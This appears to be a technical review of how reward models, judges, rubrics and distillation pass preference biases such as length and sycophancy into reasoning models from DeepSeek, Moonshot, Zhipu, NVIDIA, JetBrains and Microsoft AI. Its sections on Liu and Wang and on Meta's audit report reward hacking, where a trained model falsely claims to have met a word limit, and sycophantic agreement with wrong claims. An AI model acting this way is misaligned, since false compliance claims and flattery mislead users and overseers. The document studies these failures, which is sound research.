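$$\frac{(r_i + b) - (\bar{r} + b)}{\text{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{std}(r)}$$

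A judge's bonus for a habit affects training when only some of the responses show that habit. Suppose four letters are equally good and each deserves 6 out of 10, but two of them open with a stock phrase that raises the judge's score to 6.5. The mean is 6.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the letters with the phrase get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Training therefore makes the phrase more common. Once every letter opens with it, they all get the same bonus, which cancels out, and this reward provides no pressure to remove the phrase.

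DeepSeek answers that the judge draws on the model's full reasoning ability, which it says results in "highly robust scoring". *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) offers some earlier support, having explored how a generative reward model can improve by spending more computation on each judgement. Self-judging also avoids using a reward model weaker than the model in training, a mismatch that troubled the developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra. But a judge as capable as the writer can still share the writer's blind spots, and DeepSeek has not answered that objection because it offers no measurement of self-preference.

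### How far a judge gets without human labels

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, built a reward without any human preference annotations. Before training, GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model turns explicit constraints, such as a length limit, into code. During training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B marks each rubric item as met, partly met or not met, and separately gives the whole response a score out of 10. The reward for a prompt with explicit constraints is

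$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

where $s_r$ is the rubric score, $s_c$ the share of code checks passed and $s_g$ the general score, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Weng and colleagues lower $\alpha$ during training, so the general impression counts for less and less. A response with scores of 0.8, 1 and 0.7 gets a reward of 0.83 when $\alpha$ is 1 and 0.9 when it reaches 0.

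They first tested the grader on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that compares a grader's choices with known rankings. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 80.0% on average on its own and 85.1% with the rubrics and code checks. A preference reward model from the same Skywork series as the one behind Rufus-Air scored 84.1%, so fixing the criteria in advance did about as well on this benchmark as training on preference data. But the Skywork model did much better in the "Focus" category, which tests whether a grader recognises a good answer that stays on the subject. It scored 98.4% there, compared with 82.7% for the label-free grader.

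Weng and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with the reward, and its score rose from 59.4 to 79.8 on a creative-writing benchmark and from 14.7 to 22.0 on Arena-Hard v2. Language models grade both benchmarks, so part of the gain may reflect preferences that the judges share. Human labels are absent only from this stage, since GPT-5 and Qwen3.5 already had whatever preferences their developers had trained into them.

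In several RewardBench 2 categories, including factuality and mathematics, answers are either right or wrong. Fiction is a harder test of whether a judge can work without labels. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports how often graders picked the preferred story from a pair. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Grader | Accuracy on story pairs |
|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf language model | 60.0% |
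| Fine-tuned on its own successful reasoning | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned on the reasoning of a larger model, Qwen3-32B | 64.7% |
| Trained with GRPO | 83.2% |

The study's reference evaluator agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs, so the figures measure human taste only approximately. The gap between 60% and 83% is still large, and it supports DeepSeek's decision to train the judging with reinforcement learning instead of relying on a prompt. It also suggests that when quality is a matter of taste, a good grader needs preference labels from some source, so the size and content of DeepSeek's "minimal" set matter more than the word implies.

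Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, used preference labels only to filter training examples. Their teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, wrote a rubric for an instruction and then graded two responses in separate runs, without being shown which one the label favoured. Liu and Wang kept the example only if the preferred response got the higher score, and trained a small rubric writer and a small judge on what remained.

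This filtering also provides an outside check on how well a V4 model judges with rubrics. V4-Flash agreed with the label on 73% of 41,388 pairs, chose the other response on about 20% and scored the two equally on about 5%. Its outputs for the rest were invalid. V4-Flash's judgements clearly don't just copy the labels. Some of the disagreements may be mistakes in the labels, which came from five preference datasets and are not all reliable.

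A filter can still pass on raters' shortcuts to the students. If the labels favour long answers, the filter will discard many cases where the teacher preferred a better but shorter one. The students then learn from examples that favour longer answers, even though neither they nor the teacher was given the labels.

Liu and Wang next trained the rubric writer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its rubric led the judge to pick the response labelled as preferred. The rubrics became better at predicting preferences but matched expert-written rubrics less closely. A plausible reason is that a criterion can separate two responses without being important to the task. If the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, the criterion "covers the subject thoroughly" helps predict the label, whether or not the user asked for thoroughness.

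Higher accuracy on preference benchmarks did not guarantee a better reward either. When Liu and Wang trained models with GRPO, the most accurate of the pairwise rubric graders they compared produced a model that claimed to have met the requirements. Such a model might, for example, end a summary by stating that it has kept to the word limit. The trained model scored lower than it had before training on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. It had learned to claim compliance because such claims could earn a reward, and the grader had no means of counting words.

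Liu and Wang therefore let their own judge run short Python programs, which the teacher did in 59% of its grading runs. They also ranked the criteria. Each mandatory rule that a response satisfies adds 1 to its score, while all the softer principles together add less than 1. A response that satisfies two rules therefore outscores one that satisfies only one, however well written the second is. Microsoft AI's priority order has much the same effect.

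### Kimi and GLM

A year before V4, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the model described in *Kimi K2* (2025) with both verifiable rewards and a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model evaluates its own outputs. According to the commentary *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), most earlier attempts to have language models judge qualitative work had failed because of reward hacking.

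*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Moonshot extended this approach in the next version. Rules still grade tasks with verifiable solutions, and generative reward models grade general requests according to "Kimi's internal value criteria". These include helpfulness, relevance to the context, an appropriate level of detail, the appearance of the model's output, and strict instruction following. The criterion on detail could counter length preference if the judge applies it as written. Moonshot lists no criterion for disagreeing with a user who is wrong.

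Moonshot also uses these graders on top of verified rewards for coding and search agents. A test can show that a program works, and the grader can then assess how helpful or well presented the result is. A task can therefore count as verifiable and still train the model on somebody's idea of a good response. Estimates of the remaining preference signal based on the share of chat prompts would leave this out.

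To limit reward hacking, Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different contexts. A trick that satisfies one rubric may fail under another. Using several rubrics gives less protection against bias in the judge itself, since the same bias can affect scores under all of them.

Moonshot describes its graders' criteria but not their training data, so it is unclear whether human preference labels were used. The supervised fine-tuning data do include human annotation, along with responses from earlier Kimi models and in-house specialists. Moonshot has since released a much larger model, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), which it also trained with reinforcement learning on general, coding and agentic tasks.

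Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combines three kinds of grader, hoping that each will offset the others' weaknesses. *GLM-5* (2026) divides the goals of general reinforcement learning into correctness, "emotional intelligence" and quality on particular tasks such as translation or role-play. Rules grade whatever a program can check. Outcome reward models, which score a finished response, are consistent but easier to exploit through superficial patterns. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more from one grading to the next.

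Combining an outcome reward model with a generative one works best when the two make different mistakes. If both give longer answers higher scores, combining them makes the score less noisy but doesn't remove the bias. Zhipu does not specify the training data for either model type, so outsiders cannot judge how independent the two are.

Emotional intelligence is also the goal whose reward could most easily encourage sycophancy, because agreeing with someone is a simple way to seem empathetic. Zhipu treats correctness as a prerequisite for the other goals, but whether that is enough depends on how the scores combine when a warm answer contains a mistake. Microsoft AI has explicit rules for such conflicts, whereas Zhipu describes a blend of scores.

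Zhipu does use people in one unusual way. It adds answers by human experts to the general reinforcement learning stage as examples of style and quality, because it had found that training only on model-generated responses tends to produce text that is "often verbose, formulaic" and recognisably machine-written. Models can therefore become wordy even without human raters. The expert answers can convey human preferences without anyone comparing two responses.

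### Qwen's influence on other developers' graders

Other developers use Alibaba's Qwen models as judges and as the basis for reward models. NVIDIA made its reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano from a Qwen3 model, Rufus-Air's reward model has a Qwen3 base, and Weng and colleagues used Qwen3.5 as their judge. A leaning that Alibaba trained into Qwen could therefore carry over to models from several companies.

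It is hard to say how large that contribution is. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) outlines four stages in Qwen3's training: training on example reasoning, reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, fusion of the model's two modes of answering, and general reinforcement learning. A preference reward would fit most naturally in the last stage, but the outline does not identify the grader. For Qwen3.5, Alibaba emphasised very large numbers of simulated environments for agents, and Hugging Face's overview of the release, *Qwen3.5*, describes the details of the reinforcement learning as sparse.

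### Mellum 2 and the case for skipping preference tuning

JetBrains comes closest to reinforcement learning without a preference signal. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) describe a 12-billion-parameter coding model with one version that answers directly and another that reasons first. They chose verifiable rewards over RLHF because, they write, every training prompt "admits an unambiguous, programmatic correctness check". This spared them from training a reward model, whose noise they feared could dominate the updates.

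| Domain | Share of prompts for the reasoning version | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28% | Comparison with the known answer |
| Code | 22% | Tests |
| Instruction following | 21% | Machine-checkable constraints and formats |
| Reasoning puzzles | 13% | A separate verifier for each task |
| Tool use | 12% | Comparison with the correct calls or end state |
| Knowledge | 4% | Multiple-choice answers |

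JetBrains leaves open-ended conversational requests, such as writing a condolence letter, out of reinforcement learning because it has not found a way for a program to grade the responses. The model's manner in conversation therefore comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning, for which JetBrains included general chat and examples of safe refusals.

That data can have unintended effects. In early runs, Mellum 2 consistently introduced itself as an assistant from Google, although JetBrains had used no Google models to generate synthetic data. JetBrains corrected this with a small set of examples about the model's identity. A model could presumably also pick up another assistant's verbosity or flattery from data that nobody chose for that purpose.

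Even the reinforcement learning may not rely entirely on programmatic checks. The verification system includes a language-model judge for free-form outputs, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that every prompt has a programmatic check. The judge may only decide whether a freely worded answer matches a reference, in which case it adds little preference signal. Kojic and colleagues describe only programmatic checks for the six domains, so the judge probably handles a small share of the prompts.

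They also changed GRPO in a way that would limit the harm from a slightly biased judge. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts in its group, without division by the spread:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Two rollouts that score 0.51 and 0.49 get advantages of +0.02 and −0.02, instead of the +1 and −1 that DeepSeek's formula gives any unequal pair. Weng and colleagues also left out the division by the standard deviation when they trained against their rubric reward. Both changes stop the algorithm from magnifying a bias, though they don't remove it.

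Practitioners with small budgets often take the same route as JetBrains. Verma, whose book is about training on one or a few GPUs, writes that preference tuning is "often skipped entirely" for reasoning and agent work with verifiable rewards. Verma argues that a learned judge is unnecessary when a program can check the answer, and that models learn to exploit such judges. Verma still recommends preference tuning when tone, style or helpfulness matters and no program can measure it. The book's example of a deployed web agent is trained with SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, with preference pairs based on the verdicts of automated guardrails.

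This advice is good evidence of what practitioners do, but weaker evidence about the resulting models. Verma usually starts from an instruct model, which another developer has already trained to follow instructions and may well have trained on preferences. Skipping the preference stage at that point avoids adding a new preference signal but does not remove any earlier one.

### The documented pipelines side by side

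The table covers each model's main grader for open-ended answers during reinforcement learning. "Not specified" means the developer's description of the grader does not give enough information to classify it.

| Model | Date | Grader of open-ended answers | Human labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety | Indirect for helpfulness, through V3's labels |
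| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2025 | Generative reward model | HelpSteer3 and arena votes, plus synthetic safety data |
| Nemotron-Cascade and Cascade 2 | 2025 and 2026 | Preference reward model | Human preferences |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | Reward model that can follow written principles | HelpSteer3, arena votes and newly collected preferences |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | Generative reward models with several rubrics | Not specified for the graders |
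| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models | Expert answers as examples; not specified for the graders |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | The model itself, with rubrics | A "minimal" set of annotations |
| Mellum 2 | May 2026 | No general grader; a judge for some free-form outputs | None for a reward model |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | Reward model, language-model judges and programs | Ratings from 1 to 5 by paid annotators |
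| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Generative reward model built from Ultra | Human ratings, alongside written principles |
| Rufus-Air | 2026 | Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters | None new; any influence comes through Skywork |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | Reward model that compares answers with Gemma 4's | Includes newly collected preferences |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | October 2026 | Reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra | Inherited from Ultra's reward model |

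The table is not a representative sample. It leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, whose closed models include some of the most capable and widely used. DeepSeek and Moonshot rank their newest models behind the best proprietary ones, so open developers' practices may differ from those at the frontier. The table also omits Qwen, even though other companies use Qwen models in their graders.

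Counting the thirteen rows cannot show what proportion of reasoning models learn from human preferences. NVIDIA accounts for six of the rows, and some of its models share preference data or a reward model, so they do not represent six independent decisions to keep human labels. Developers may also be more likely to describe a new grading method than a routine purchase of annotations, which would make human preferences look rarer than they are.

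## Preference judgements carried by fine-tuning and distillation data

A model can learn someone's preferences about answers even if its developer uses no reward models or judges in reinforcement learning. This can happen when the model is fine-tuned on text that a reward model chose from several candidates, or on text written by another company's preference-trained model. It can also happen when the model is distilled from a teacher that was trained on preferences.

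Nemotron 3.5 Lightning probably acquired preference judgements through its fine-tuning data. Its reinforcement learning apparently used only verifiable rewards, but NVIDIA fine-tuned it on the text part of the data prepared for the larger 3.5 Super. The chat examples in that data include responses from Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models.

### Keeping the highest-ranked answer

For the chat data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the developers took opening prompts from Chatbot Arena and from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They sampled several responses to each prompt from Zhipu's GLM-5 and used one of NVIDIA's generative reward models to select the best. They then trained Ultra to reproduce that response through supervised fine-tuning, which uses no score.

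Selection of this kind can magnify a small bias. Suppose GLM-5 writes a long answer half the time, all its answers are equally good, and the reward model breaks ties in favour of length. With $n$ candidates and a probability $p$ that any one of them is long, the chance that the winner is long is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With four candidates, long answers would make up $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94%, of the student's examples, although the model that wrote them produced long answers only half the time.

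The developers extended these exchanges into longer conversations by having a language model play the user, with instructions to use strategies such as asking for clarification and challenging assumptions. They sometimes left a weaker response in an earlier turn, and they trained Ultra only on the last response. Such data could make the model less likely to give in when challenged if the reward model scores answers that hold to a correct claim higher, or more likely to if it scores apologies higher. The developers do not report which it scored higher.

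Selection rules can also change response length without a preference judgement. For long documents, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes generating eight reasoning traces per question, finding the majority answer and keeping the shortest trace that reached it. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA discarded reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens because it wanted well-developed reasoning. A model trained on the second set may reason at length even if no rater favoured long answers.

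### Answers written by another company's model

The fine-tuning data for Nemotron 3 Super includes text from models by six other developers: OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu. NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 to refresh several sets, including those for mathematics, coding and science. The table covers sets for which NVIDIA describes both the models and the filters.

| Data | Models used | Filter |
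|---|---|---|
| General chat, reused from Nemotron 3 Nano | GPT-OSS-120B and two Qwen3-235B models | Rules against malformed, repetitive and political text |
| Financial questions | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B picks the best of five answers, then Qwen3-30B removes incomplete ones |
| Customer-service conversations with tools | Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B | A language-model judge checks the outcome and the steps |
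| General tool use | DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 | Judges check each turn and the whole exchange, alongside rules |
| Programming from a command line | Qwen3-Coder-480B and MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-OSS-120B removes unsuitable tasks |

Most of these judges check whether an answer is right or complete. The one for financial questions, for instance, compares numerical accuracy, method and logic. Chat leaves the most room for taste, and NVIDIA describes no ranking step for it. Nano's developers gave the three models real users' prompts and had the same models simulate the user in later turns. Super therefore learned from these models' tone and level of detail largely as they were, including any effects of their own preference training. OLMo 3's preference pairs also draw on Qwen's answers, but use them for contrastive training.

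NVIDIA audited Nano's synthetic data and found that some teacher models occasionally wrote reasoning and answers that sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalist narratives. It removed responses containing patterns such as "our values". Searching for phrases works only for biases with telltale wording. It can't detect excess length, and flattery can take too many forms for a list of phrases to cover.

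How strongly the chat examples shape the model also depends on how the training loss weights them. For Super, NVIDIA first averaged the loss over all output tokens in a batch, then switched to averaging within each conversation before averaging across conversations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_c \sum_{t \in c} \ell_t}{\sum_c n_c}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{conversation}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_c \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{t \in c} \ell_t$$

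Here $\ell_t$ is the loss on one token, $n_c$ is the number of output tokens in conversation $c$, and $B$ is the number of conversations. If a batch contains one 20,000-token proof and one 500-token chat reply, the reply has about 2% of the weight under the first formula and 50% under the second. NVIDIA made the change to restore performance on long inputs that need short outputs. The change also gave short chat replies, and the style of the models that wrote them, influence far beyond their share of tokens late in fine-tuning.

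### Distillation in DeepSeek-V4

For V4, DeepSeek largely kept the pipeline of its predecessor, V3.2, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports that on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" the mixed reinforcement learning stage. More than ten specialist teachers, in domains such as mathematics, coding, agentic work and instruction following, train one student. As with Nemotron 3 Ultra, training moves the student's token probabilities towards those of the relevant teacher:

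$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

The student is $\pi_\theta$, the teachers are $\pi_{E_1}, \dots, \pi_{E_N}$, and $w_i$ is the weight on teacher $\pi_{E_i}$. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities.

Suppose a reply can open with either "Great" or "The". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is

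$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.6} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} \approx 0.33$$

Training lowers this by making "Great" more likely. The teacher may have learned that opening because a judge rewarded praise for the user's question, but the student receives only the teacher's probabilities.

DeepSeek compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary at each position, whereas NVIDIA compares them only for the token the student wrote. Both methods update the student in the same direction on average, but DeepSeek's updates are less noisy.

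In DeepSeek-R1, preference rewards acted directly on the released model during its last 400 training steps. In V4 they act on the specialists, and the merged model takes on their habits without a judge scoring its responses at that stage. Its style can therefore vary with the type of request, since a mathematical explanation follows one teacher and an instruction-following task another. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different length penalties, so the length of V4's reasoning also depends partly on its teachers. The weights $w_i$ reflect each teacher's importance, but DeepSeek does not give their values, so the share of any one teacher cannot be calculated.

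### Does a teacher's style survive distillation?

The evidence is mixed on whether distillation passes a teacher's preferences to its student. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher was told to use only Spanish while teaching science to a 1.5-billion-parameter student. The student picked up Spanish under most training methods, but not under on-policy distillation with reverse divergence, the combination DeepSeek uses. When the student trained on text the teacher had written, it picked up Spanish even with reverse divergence.

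Writing in Spanish may be an unusually easy habit to keep out of the student. The formula weights each mismatch by the student's own probability, so training does little to raise the probability of a word the student almost never writes. Chat models already often add another paragraph or open with a compliment, so those habits may transfer more easily. *ErrOPD* (2026), which used teachers deliberately trained to make errors, supports this distinction. It found that on-policy distillation could delay a rare error without blocking it, while an error tied to a decision the student often makes could transfer immediately. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) also found that distilled vision-language models inherited their teachers' biases and failure modes. None of these experiments tested length preference or sycophancy.

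Developers may also combine the two methods. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that distillation worked poorly when teacher and student had learned from different fine-tuning data, so its developers first gave the student a light round of supervised fine-tuning on data like the teacher's. The distilled student then scored 46.7 on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, compared with 35.3 without that round. If a developer did the same with a chat teacher, the student would imitate written examples before distillation began, which is the condition under which Spanish transferred to the student.

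Ultra closed between 17% and more than 100% of the gap to its teachers, depending on the benchmark, but the published comparison does not cover the tone or length of chat answers. For 3.5 Super, NVIDIA found that chat quality improved more slowly than agentic and reasoning skills in the first round of distillation, so it gave chat more weight in the second round, evidently expecting the alignment teacher's preferences to transfer with more training.

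A change in response length after distillation may come from the method rather than an inherited preference. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies a length shortcut in the method. When an algorithm adds up the differences between teacher and student over a whole response, the total depends on the number of tokens, so a student can improve it by changing length without reasoning any better. NVIDIA's version for 3.5 Super updates each token on its own comparison, which should weaken this incentive.

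### MAI-Thinking-1 without outside teachers

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from third-party models, which ruled out one source of preference judgements. It argues that abilities copied from another model are harder to steer and less robust. It also used no model-generated text in pretraining and tried to remove such text from the sources it collected.

Microsoft AI's own preferences still reach the merged model, because it learns to imitate responses from the helpfulness and safety specialist, which was trained partly with the preference reward model. The company used language-model judges and simpler filters to select that specialist's responses for correctness, style, structure and the absence of known defects. For the science and coding specialist, it kept several correct responses per problem and removed only those with degenerate reasoning. The merged model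 trained on the combined responses for four passes.

Avoiding outside teachers makes it easier to trace where the merged model's preferences came from, because one company holds the human ratings, the reward model and the specialist's responses.

### When the judge is related to the teacher

Language-model judges can favour their own writing, a tendency known as self-preference. Li, Sun and colleagues tested whether a judge also favours student models trained on its writing in *Preference Leakage* (2025). They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. Starting from base models reduced the risk that the students had already learned another assistant's style. The three models that wrote the training answers then compared the students' responses on Arena-Hard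 and AlpacaEval 2.0.

If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$, the preference leakage score for two models is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-\bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right), \qquad \bar{W}_i = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}, \quad \bar{W}_j = \frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%, the score is 20%. The GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6% with Mistral students, equivalent to a split of about 62 to 38, and 27.9% with Qwen students. The Llama and Gemini pair scored 16.4% with Mistral students and 21.9% with Qwen students, but the GPT-4o and Llama pair scored only −0.1% and 1.7%.

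Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the data | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote the data, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge wrote the data, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| The judge and the writer belong to the same model series | 8.9% |
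| The judge and the writer belong to different series from one developer | 2.8% |

The two results for student-generated data matter most for modern pipelines, which often have several generations of models. The judge's preferences passed through an intermediate model to a new student with little loss.

Leakage also depended heavily on the training method, falling from 23.6% under supervised fine-tuning to 5.2% under DPO, where the related model only chose between two responses. A teacher model's text may therefore carry its style more strongly than its choices do. Leakage rose with the share of synthetic data, with no clear safe threshold, and was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

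The judges recognised their students' writing with only 30% to 53% accuracy. A small classifier trained to tell three students' responses apart was 82.4% accurate, so the students had acquired distinct styles. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic traits, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The leakage score measures disagreement between two judges. It includes no human verdict, so it cannot show which judge is wrong. Both pairs with high leakage involve Gemini, and the tests of relatedness, training method and data mixture used only the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. The results establish that leakage can be large, but not how large it usually is.

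The Nemotron models have a similar overlap. NVIDIA built the reward models for Nano and Super from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, one of the three models that generated their chat data. During reinforcement learning, the reward models may therefore favour responses in the style that Nano and Super learned from that Qwen model. Training the reward models on human preferences may have weakened this bias, but NVIDIA does not measure it.

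### Why auditors find so little to inspect

An auditor with access to a reward model can compare its scores for two equally good answers of different lengths. This test isn't possible with fine-tuning data alone, which contains the answer a developer kept, usually without the score used to select it or the rejected alternatives. If another company's model wrote the answer, the evidence about that model's preferences is in that company's training records.

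Distillation leaves slightly more to examine if the developer releases the teacher model. An auditor could then measure how likely the teacher is to open with praise or to keep writing after a complete answer. The auditor could not tell from those probabilities whether a habit came from human raters, a judge's rubric or example text.

Li and colleagues' classifier suggests that auditors could sometimes trace a model's style to its teacher. To find out whether a selection step favoured length, auditors would also need the rejected candidates, so they could compare answers of similar quality to the same prompt.

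## Tests of preference data, reward models and judges for rater shortcuts

Several teams have tested people's recorded choices, finished reward models and language-model judges for rater shortcuts. Some evaluators favour long answers and others penalize them, and a simple correction removes much of this error. The same correction failed on the preference for answers that agree with the user, which appeared in all five reward models in the most detailed test.

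### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

Counting agreeable answers measures sycophancy poorly because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore counted inappropriate agreement, in which a response validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that needs correction or qualification.

A prompted language model grades each response. Given a label for the user's claim, such as valid, contested, invalid or unverifiable, it scores the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). A response counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the response calls the science "complex and still debated". The response is sycophantic, even though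 it never agrees outright, because it treats a settled question as open.

The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 responses, and experts' consensus labels on 92.9% of another 99. An error rate of 7 or 8% is large compared with some of the effects below. Random errors would mostly make a difference between two conditions harder to detect, but a grader that misses the same errors the models make could bias the comparison.

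### Agreement in three sets of human choices

Bhattacharjee and colleagues first applied the grader to three datasets of human choices. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful response. Chatbot Arena collects votes from its users, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The table compares preferred responses with the alternatives, using only exchanges in which the user made a claim.

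| Dataset | Margin (points) | Preferred response more agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Tied | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

The margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. It depends partly on how many pairs tie. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

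The Bradley–Terry formula turns these shares into reward. A reward model that knew only which response was more agreeable would learn to score it higher by the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{35.5}{24.9} \approx 0.35 \ \text{(HH-RLHF)}, \qquad \ln\frac{15.8}{14.3} \approx 0.10 \ \text{(Community Alignment)}$$

For comparison, a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. The pressure towards agreement is modest, and it varies more than threefold depending on the dataset.

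Raters may have had good reason to prefer agreement, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also split the pairs by the type of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
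| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

They conclude that the evidence weakens the simple account that raters generally prefer flattery, because the margins are often largest where agreement is appropriate. HH-RLHF fits this fairly well, with a margin of about 15 points for valid claims and 3.4 points for invalid moral ones.

Chatbot Arena fits it badly. Its largest margin in the table, 23.4 points, is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, a category that includes one-sided accounts of a quarrel with an absent person. That figure may be imprecise, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues included any category with more than 100 pairs, and near that minimum, sampling error could move the margin by about 13 points either way. But the margin for contested moral claims is also high, and the overall margin in Chatbot Arena rises from 7.8 points when the stakes are low to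 16.3 when they are high, whereas in HH-RLHF it falls from 12.5 to 2.9.

This matters for current models because NVIDIA trained the reward models for Nemotron 3 Nano and Super partly on arena votes. The audit did not cover HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's other public source.

If a reward model's training data contains many examples of responses correctly agreeing with users, the model may also learn to score agreement highly whether or not the user is right.

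### The earlier evidence from Sharma and colleagues

The claim that human preferences teach sycophancy rests largely on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They found sycophancy in five AI assistants. To look for a cause, they labelled features of the responses in HH-RLHF, a human preference dataset, and used a Bayesian regression to estimate how each feature affected a rater's choice. Raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

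Sharma and colleagues also found that preference models, which are reward models trained on such choices, often ranked a response that agreed with the user above a correct one. When the researchers optimized Anthropic's Claude 2 harder against a preference model, some forms of sycophancy increased.

The two teams found effects in the same direction in HH-RLHF but measured different things. One team's regression estimates the effect of matching the user's beliefs while holding the other labelled features constant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' margin is a raw difference, so it also includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany agreement, such as warmth or length. Their analysis has the advantage of separating valid claims from invalid ones.

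The Meta audit also examined only the labels, and the team did not train a reward model on them. It therefore qualifies the claim that raters reward sycophancy, but not Sharma and colleagues' findings about preference models and optimization. Optimization could still turn a modest lean toward sycophancy in the labels into a large one in a trained assistant.

### Rubrics that reward agreement

A rubric can encourage sycophancy without any new human votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 harmless-sounding values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They chose these values because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. The 20 came from a list of 3,602 drawn from an existing catalogue of values in real conversations with AI.

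Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote a rubric for each value from instructions that did not mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric still penalized responses that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that prioritized its opposite.

The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small Meta model, on each rubric. They used GRPO with a language-model judge and about 31,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. The gap below is the average rate of inappropriate agreement under the rubrics that emphasized a value minus the average rate under their opposites.

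| Training steps | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

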